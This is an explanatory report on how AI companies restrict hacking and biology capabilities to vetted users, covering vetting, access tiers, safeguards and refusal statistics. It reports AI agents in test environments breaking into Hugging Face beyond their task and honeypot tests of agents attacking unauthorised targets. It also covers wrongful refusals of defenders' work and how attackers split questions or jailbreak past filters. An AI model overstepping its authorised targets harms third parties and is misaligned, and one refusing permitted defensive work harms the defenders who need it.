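# Restricting hazardous AI capabilities to vetted users

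## What vetted access is and why AI companies use it

Vetted access means withholding some of an AI model's abilities from the general public and opening them to people and organisations that pass a check. AI companies apply it mainly to hacking and biology, where knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help both people who protect others and people who want to harm them. Applicants show who they are, explain their work and accept terms of use. The company then gives them answers that it refuses to other customers. In cybersecurity, the programmes of 2026 include OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program.

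OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, a company post from May 2026, includes an example in which a user asks GPT-5.5 to write and document a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system. A security team that has just repaired its server may want this code to test whether the repair worked. A criminal would make the same request to attack servers that have not yet been repaired, so the wording does not show which of them is asking.

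By default, GPT-5.5 did not write the exploit it was asked for. Either an automatic check flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model offered safer substitutes, such as a tool that looks for affected software versions. When a customer in Trusted Access for Cyber sent the same request, the model wrote a vulnerable test server, the exploit and the instructions. The response differed because OpenAI knew more about that customer.

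*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful question into several harmless-looking ones like this, and a filter that judges each question by its content may pass them all. Models do look for signs of the user's purpose in the conversation, but the user can make these up. Wybitul therefore wants information from outside the chat that is hard to fake, such as an identity document, a university affiliation or a government certificate.

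Honest users gain little by stating their purpose in the chat. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. When students mentioned their authority, for instance by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), the models refused 21.8% of requests, against 11.6% without such a remark. Refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the remarks, which suggests that the gap was not only due to students mentioning their authority on more delicate requests. The models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. There is still some reason not to rely on such remarks, because a model that complied whenever a user wrote "blue team" would comply for anyone who wrote it.

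### The parts of an access programme

A programme of this kind has six parts: an applicant, a check, a tier, a usage agreement, monitoring and removal.

The applicant may be a single researcher or an organisation that will share the access among its staff. Vetting is the check used to decide whether to grant the applicant access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides it into a policy on which uses deserve access and a policy on which users to trust. To vet users, it suggests using government ID, lists of known terrorists, and the applicant's past queries to the model. Banks do something similar under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify customers, assess their risk and monitor their conduct.

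Identity verification, which confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, is the cheap part of vetting. Wybitul estimates that commercial services cost under $2 per user. Because verification doesn't show why someone wants access, he would rely on it only for moderately risky material, mostly to deter abuse and leave a record for investigators. For riskier material, he would ask for a professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate.

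Successful applicants enter an access tier, a level of permission with its own entry conditions and limits on what the model will do. They also accept a usage agreement, a contract that sets out what they may do with the model and what happens if they break the terms. The company then monitors their use. It usually starts with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block or flag requests and answers that look dangerous, and passes the worrying cases to human reviewers. Some defenders will dislike being monitored because their requests can contain clients' data or details of their own security.

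A banned user may come back under another name, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, lists know-your-customer (KYC) checks strong enough to stop a banned user from opening new accounts at scale.

### What a tier can change

A company can vary, from tier to tier, which model it offers, how strict the safeguards are, and how much use it allows.

Offering different models to different groups of users gives the firmest separation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call training a separate model for each group, without the subjects that group should not have, the "gold standard". A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, achieves little against a model that never learned the subject. This approach is expensive because every combination of subjects needs its own training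 run.

Roland and colleagues propose a method that takes less training than building separate models. During training, each sensitive subject gets a small add-on module, which learns most of what is specific to that subject. The operator later switches the module off for users without clearance. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. For five combinations of subjects, the method took a fifth as much training as five separate models and worked nearly as well. Neither method removes a subject entirely. In a small experiment on children's stories, a model with one story topic switched off handled that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A model trained without the topic did as well as the ordinary model did after 65%. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, which is small by the standards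 of the leading companies.

As of May 2026, OpenAI's programme mostly changes the safeguards. Trusted Access for Cyber provides the same GPT-5.5 with classifiers that block less. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, differs mainly in being trained to refuse less, and OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of skill. OpenAI's post compares how the two responded to a follow-up request to run the exploit against a named live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered a safer check, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack program and used it to break into a test service.

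This design is vulnerable to jailbreaks because the public model has much the same capabilities as the restricted one. Anyone who can jailbreak the public model has less need to pass the check.

Limits on how much a customer can use a model are less targeted. A quota does not stop someone from getting one dangerous answer, but it slows down someone who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws. The *Preparedness Framework* mentions rate limits and permission to fine-tune a model (train it further on one's own data) as conditions that may vary between customers.

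### Three failures and a wrongful refusal

Vetted access can fail to prevent harm in three ways. The company may approve a bad applicant, who has either forged documents or genuine documents and harmful intentions. Access may pass from an approved user to an outsider, which is called diversion in export control, because a thief steals a password, an employee lends out an account or a firm resells its access. Finally, an approved user may start misusing the access, like a penetration tester (someone whom clients pay to break into their systems) who tries to break into the systems of a company that never agreed to it.

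Stricter vetting mainly helps keep out bad applicants. It doesn't stop someone from using a stolen password, so OpenAI required individual members who use its most permissive models to turn on phishing-resistant login protection from June 1, 2026. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on systems had it. If an approved user starts misusing the model, the company has to rely on monitoring and removal. A programme that admits whole organisations relies more on these later defences, since one approval may cover many employees whom the AI company has never checked.

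The opposite error is to refuse an honest person. Every request in the student competition was legitimate, yet Campbell and colleagues counted refusals in 12.2% of cases. Refusals were most common for requests about system hardening (closing weak points in one's own systems), at 43.8%, followed by the analysis of malicious software, at 34.3%. No requests about reading log files were refused. The count is broad because it includes evasive answers and answers too general to be useful, which the researchers detected by matching patterns in the text. Even so, refusals hurt defenders more than attackers, because a defender loses time in the middle of an attack, while an attacker can pick a tool that never refuses.

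Vetting can reduce this error or add to it. According to Wybitul, if a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users are no worse off, since they can ignore the offer. But if it requires verification for material that was previously open, every honest user of that material gives up time and privacy. He thinks this burden is justified in pathogen biology because he estimates that even a crude rule covering all pathogen-related queries would affect only 0.85% of queries to a general-purpose model.

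That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the burden would fall almost entirely on biologists, doctors and students, some of whom would face it every day. Wybitul acknowledges that researchers in some countries cannot get the certificates a company might demand, and suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

### Structured access and differential access

The idea is a few years older than the programmes. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) responded to a debate over which AI research to publish and which to keep secret. He argued that no choice of what to publish can separate good uses from bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so released the model without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users could not run it, while others got the full model working with substitute code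 they found online.

Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely, within limits. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI approved the users and sorted uses into those it considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. Shevlane's chapter already describes most parts of a present-day programme, including vetting, tiers, quotas, monitoring and the power to withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. These controls work best if users never hold a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer cannot check who the users are, and users can remove the safeguards through further training.

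Shevlane anticipated the complaint that this hands power to AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that a free download lets people use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it.

In 2025 a version of the idea for cybersecurity appeared under the name of differential access. Structured access is mainly about preventing harm, and differential access adds the aim of giving defenders a lead over attackers. It offers developers a range of three approaches:

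- Promote Access, for low-risk abilities: the developer releases them widely and may even help defenders to adopt them, with discounts for example.
- Manage Access, for the middle of the range: the developer checks identities and grants more to some defenders than to others.
- Deny by Default, for abilities that could give a small criminal group the power of a state's hackers: only a few selected defenders get in.

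On this view, some defenders should get access even under Deny by Default, because a hostile state may steal or build an equivalent model, and defenders without access would have no experience with one. The choice of approach depends on how capable the model is, how securely a defender can handle it, and how many other people that defender protects. Large software makers do well on the last two criteria. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are frequent targets but often have few security staff, so they tend to get access later. The proposed remedy is to favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms, but this helps organisations like hospitals only to the extent that the benefits reach them.

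*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues against the most restrictive option, a fully closed model. Such a model may reduce misuse, but its defensive benefits can stay narrow, outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and the outcome depends on the vendor's private decisions about who gets access. Verified access for more defenders is the middle course.

In autumn 2026, Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposed a broader scheme that would sort all AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would be deliberately limited in capability and open to everyone, including anonymous users. Systems for exploration, meaning research and development, would require registration and identity checks, which would become stricter as capability rises. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with full records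 of use. Each system would be assessed on capability, autonomy, field of use and intended purpose, and placed in the highest tier that any of these indicates. Independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would define the tiers.

Their tiers apply to whole systems, whereas OpenAI's apply to customers of a single model. Taken literally, their scheme would put the most capable general-purpose models, which companies now sell to almost anyone, behind a vetting process. A student who wanted help with an essay would have to use a weaker model because the stronger one can also hack. Customer-level tiers avoid this but rely on safeguards that someone may get around.

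### Vetted access in companies' safety frameworks

Vetted access also has a place in safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed those of twelve companies. A typical framework names levels of dangerous capability and the protective measures required at each, and it may provide for a pause if the measures fall short. If a model crosses such a level, the company can try to make it safe enough for the public, keep it in-house, or take the intermediate step of releasing it only to vetted users.

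OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires the company to argue, before it releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, that it has dealt with every plausible route to severe harm by malicious users. OpenAI may argue that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access will not use it for severe harm. The framework calls the third argument "Trust-based Access", and its examples include know-your-customer (KYC) checks and a gradual release to wider groups.

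Vetting has a smaller role in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. Its protections against chemical and biological weapons include access controls for trusted users, who are exempt from some of the classifiers that block everyone else. Vetting there spares legitimate users wrongful refusals, while in OpenAI's framework it can be part of the case for releasing the model at all.

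Neither document commits the company to a particular vetting standard. OpenAI says its examples are illustrative and should not be read as a checklist. Stelling and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely in the twelve frameworks, where phrases such as "may consider" left major decisions to the companies' discretion. They gave the frameworks a median score of 18% against established risk management practice.

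In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the company's first such rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

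## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI had already been running a programme for vetted security workers for seven months when it rated Astra "Critical". The programme began on February 5, 2026, as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, and is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for work that imitates what an attacker would do.

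### From a pilot to two tiers

The pilot accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity and the first of its models to get that rating. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, but added safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some honest security work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Teams that needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

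On April 14, OpenAI added more tiers and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first model it trained specially for the programme. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model refuses less than GPT-5.4 and can analyse software without its source code. OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, which indicates scale rather than a count of members. US government agencies could not use the new model at first, though OpenAI was discussing access with them, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*.

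GPT-5.5-Cyber came out on May 7 as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, and the full version followed on June 22. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. According to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), the people who responded to the break-in could not use frontier models for the job. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that other defenders were also running into high refusal rates at several AI companies.

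On August 10, OpenAI split the programme into Blue and Red and released GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. The first customers to get the model included Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and PwC, according to The Hacker News (2026). A day later, OpenAI also began offering both tiers through Amazon's cloud service. In April, OpenAI had warned that it may know less about who is using a model, and why, when customers access the model through another company's platform.

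When OpenAI released Astra to the public in September, the model would review code and write repairs but would not produce proof-of-concept exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, followed on November 5. OpenAI gave it first to a small group of Red customers and promised it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks.

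### The rules in late November 2026

What a customer gets depends on both the tier and the model. OpenAI set out the combinations on its help page, where "reduced refusals" means that the safeguards block less:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
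| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference to the newest general models. This matters most to people who work alone, because OpenAI does not take individual applications for Red, though it has made exceptions for a few people. An independent researcher who passes every check normally gets reduced refusals only on older models. The main alternative is an early test of Astra for defensive work, which OpenAI said on November 5 it was opening to more organisations and individual researchers.

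### How applicants get in

Individuals apply through an online form and must be at least 18. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, applicants in April proved their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed.

In a company, any user can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Governments have their own form. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and its security skills, the defensive work they plan, and the account they will use. It may also ask for evidence of identity or trustworthiness. It then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how far the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI can refuse anyone, and no contract or purchase guarantees access.

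Admitted users must also secure their accounts. OpenAI first required phishing-resistant logins in June and has since tightened this condition. From September 1, it required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak. Chong (2026) announced the change in July in *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, on the website of Yubico, which sells these keys. A thief who steals a password still cannot log in without the physical key.

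According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), organisations in Red must use single sign-on, where staff log in through one company system, and that system must require a second proof of identity. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup. By default, requests to the model from a customer's own software must come from an approved network address, which makes a stolen access key much less useful to an outsider.

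Members also accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids breaking into systems without permission and covers dual-use work done with malicious intent or beyond the permission granted. They may test only systems they own or are explicitly authorised to test. They may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into products for their own customers.

Reduced refusals are off by default for staff at an approved organisation. An administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to switch them on before making a request. These settings limit how many people can use the access under a single approval and let the employer decide which staff to trust.

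Some safeguards remain after approval, even in Red, but members can ask OpenAI's support staff to review blocked defensive requests. Access can also end when OpenAI retires a model. OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers and will remove it from its API on February 1, 2027.

### The same request at different levels

In OpenAI's React example from May, only GPT-5.5-Cyber helped with the request to run the exploit against a named live server. Nothing in that request showed that the user owned the server or had permission to attack it, so at the most permissive access level OpenAI had to establish the user's authorisation outside the conversation.

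OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the answers to a single request at four levels of access. The user asked for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and reads the cookies saved in a browser. Criminals use such programs to take over accounts, and security testers use them to show clients what an intruder could reach. GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with its usual safeguards and under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, even though it was a Red model, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped.

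Blue made no difference here because OpenAI blocks requests in two separate ways, and Blue removes only one of them. It removes the classifiers that run outside the model and screen requests, but the model's own training to refuse is the same for every customer. To get past those refusals, a customer needs a model that OpenAI has trained differently.

OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. For these requests, almost all of the difference comes from the special Cyber models. The test provides little evidence about everyday defensive work, which is what Blue is for. It also measures how often a model responds, not how often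 its answer works.

### From fewer refusals to greater skill

The first GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, so OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most security work. The June update, which OpenAI described as "more permissive and more capable", improved GPT-5.5-Cyber's skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

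OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for both purposes. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to its sometimes shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600.

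According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks and has the same "Critical" rating, while GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated "High". But Irregular, a security lab that evaluated GPT-6 Cyber, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. If Irregular is right, the extra check for GPT-6 Cyber mostly controls who gets a model that refuses fewer requests, and much still depends on the safeguards around Astra, which is available to the public.

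Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has fixed many of them. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that they also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. The exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many exploits.

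These figures come from research campaigns that OpenAI reported itself, so they reveal more about what the model can do when experts use it than about what customers have gained. One customer, the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional attempts. None of the figures covers misuse, such as how many members OpenAI has caught attacking systems without permission. The Linux result also suggests what a dishonest member could do.

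### Identity and intention

OpenAI argued in April for admitting as many legitimate defenders as possible. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification and know-your-customer checks, and to automate them over time so that small teams could qualify as well as large companies. Part of the argument was that keeping defenders out would waste a lead that was going to shrink anyway. Attackers were already experimenting with AI, and OpenAI had predicted in February that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

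The present rules follow this argument only in part. The requirements to be over 18 and hold a valid ID are objective, but how much an applicant can strengthen the "ecosystem" is a matter of judgement. Individuals cannot apply for Red, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to customers it selected. The company said in April that its more permissive models would need more restrictive deployment, so its case for broad access applies mainly to Blue.

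A more basic objection is that an identity check does not show what someone intends to do. OpenAI acknowledged much of this in May, when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An ID helps only with the first of these.

For the other two, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on limits to approved use. It accepts that no system can fully prevent misuse without severely hampering defenders, so it combines several layers of protection. Monitoring is harder for customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, and OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict the arrangement for its more permissive models. Customers who use zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber must also set up a feature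 called Private Safety Processing.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult task surrounded by other services that are easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

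This is a good result for an honest customer whose agent might otherwise enter someone else's system. It does much less to stop a dishonest customer, because the customer tells the model what it may attack. In Poireault's report, Goller similarly thinks that the controls that matter are limits on what an agent can see and reach, which are set in the user's infrastructure rather than in the model. A careful customer will set these limits, but someone who joined the programme to attack others has no reason to.

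In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) is more concerned about people without access. Large companies depend on open-source software, which independent maintainers often look after without a security budget. These maintainers have to deal with the flaws AI tools find, while the best tools go to companies that can afford them. According to TrustList, GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) it reads and $100 per million it writes.

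By April, OpenAI's Codex for Open Source programme had given more than 1,000 projects free security scanning. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. But a maintainer without an approved organisation still cannot apply for Red. O'Shei welcomes the head start for vetted defenders but expects equivalent models to become widely accessible, and maintainers' software will then have to withstand attacks that use them.

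## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began by withholding a whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI's programme began by reducing refusals for vetted customers. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software, and gave it only to members of a new partnership called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also ran a separate scheme for security workers, the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its less powerful models. In October it merged the two into one programme with three tiers.

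### A model for selected partners

The 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing are Anthropic, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the hardware makers Apple and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

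Mythos Preview was good at hacking because it was good at programming. A model that can understand and change complex software can also find weak points in it. Offering the programming skill to everyone would therefore have meant offering the hacking skill too, unless Anthropic had safeguards that blocked only the hacking.

Anthropic wanted Glasswing to give defenders time to fix their software before criminals had similar models. The head start was never fully exclusive, because people outside the partnership got into Mythos Preview that same month.

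On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. A major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

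Even so, the partnership remained tiny compared with the need Anthropic described. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the strongest tools. It also expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

### One model with two names

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that no AI developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release, meaning strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let ordinary work through. A week later, it nevertheless announced a public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says Fable 5 passed some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

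Anthropic had mostly given up on separating harmful security requests from legitimate ones. Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work in general, including work that defenders needed, while vetted partners used Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In June, a US export directive temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, trains its Cyber models separately to refuse less.

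Anthropic's approach makes it easy to admit a customer because nobody has to build another model. Like OpenAI's design, it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, since only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking skills.

### The three tiers

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access tiers on October 6. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find out how a real intruder could get in.

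Every tier now includes Mythos 5.2, and the safeguards block less at higher tiers. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as they stood after the release of Mythos 5.2 in November. API keys are codes that let a customer's own software use the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, building attack detection, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
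| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's or firm's record in security testing | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
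| Security controls | Two-step login; API keys replaced every seven days. From December 15, 2026: phishing-resistant login and no long-lived API keys | Phishing-resistant login, API keys replaced every seven days, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | None; Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

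Red Team applicants must provide much more evidence than fits in the table. An in-house red team must prove that its employer has a serious security programme, for instance with a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test beforehand. It must show some skill through professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

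A testing firm may need only one public credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

These demands go further than an identity check because Anthropic also learns what the applicant has done before. The confirmation about approved tests is weaker evidence because it concerns future tests, so Anthropic cannot check it when it admits the team.

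Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most such companies to use Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members are an exception. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that they would move into the Specialized tier, although Anthropic had originally picked them for the importance of their software.

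Anthropic tested the boundaries between access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-step attacks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

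The result is reassuring about Defense Access, which Anthropic grants quickly and to many people. It is weaker evidence of how well that tier serves honest defenders, because the test consists of attacks and does not count wrongful refusals. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards made no difference to these attacks, so protection against a dishonest customer depends on the admission check, monitoring and removal.

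Some activity remains forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- interference in elections
- any request with a stated malicious intent.

Todd reported that Anthropic still blocks some activities in real time in the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems. The rule about stated intent will catch few serious criminals, because they can avoid stating their intentions. Approval does not change the biology safeguards.

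### Rules against passing access on

By default, customers may use the programme only for security work on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. Independent researchers may also look for flaws in other people's software, as long as they report what they find and are not working for a client. If a company hires outside testers, the testing firm must submit its own application.

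In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. Every administrator in Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, takes up a seat. If an organisation in Console exceeds its seat limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within it. This penalty gives the customer a strong reason to keep count and makes it harder for a large company to turn one approval into access for hundreds of staff.

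Security firms often want to use the model for their customers, which Anthropic calls external use. Each service or product needs its own approval, and a company officer has to sign off on it. Anthropic recognises three kinds:

- **Managed service:** the firm's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed, such as a list of flaws. Anthropic accepts applications.
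- **Constrained product:** customers use a tool built on Claude but cannot give the model instructions or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products under Defense Access, with data retention switched on.
- **Unconstrained product:** any other product for customers, such as one that lets them write their own prompts. Anthropic does not accept applications yet.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026) explains the reasoning behind these categories. The danger is greatest when users have direct access to the model and can try to steer it towards harm. Users who receive only a suggested repair or a security alert have far less to work with. On the same day, Anthropic began running its code-scanning product, Claude Security, on Mythos 5. Business customers could scan their own code with the model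 but could not ask it for an exploit.

Limiting the output reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An attacker who has got somebody else's code can still use a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw in it. But the report is less useful than a model that also writes the attack, because the attacker still has to write it themselves.

A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic may remove it. To detect this and other misuse, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data, by default for 30 days for Mythos models. Amazon Bedrock does not yet let people review what the automatic checks flag, so most Bedrock customers cannot join the programme through it.

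Organisations that already had an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. For others, Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automatic checks on data stored in the customer's own systems. That should suit customers whose prompts contain secrets, such as details of their own weaknesses.

### Whom Anthropic may refuse

An early October version of the help page also explained why an organisation might not get access, though the later version omits the list. Anthropic gave these grounds:

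- The organisation's main business is not defensive.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- Local laws or other conditions create a risk that someone could divert the access or compel the organisation to hand it over.
- The organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- The organisation does not meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

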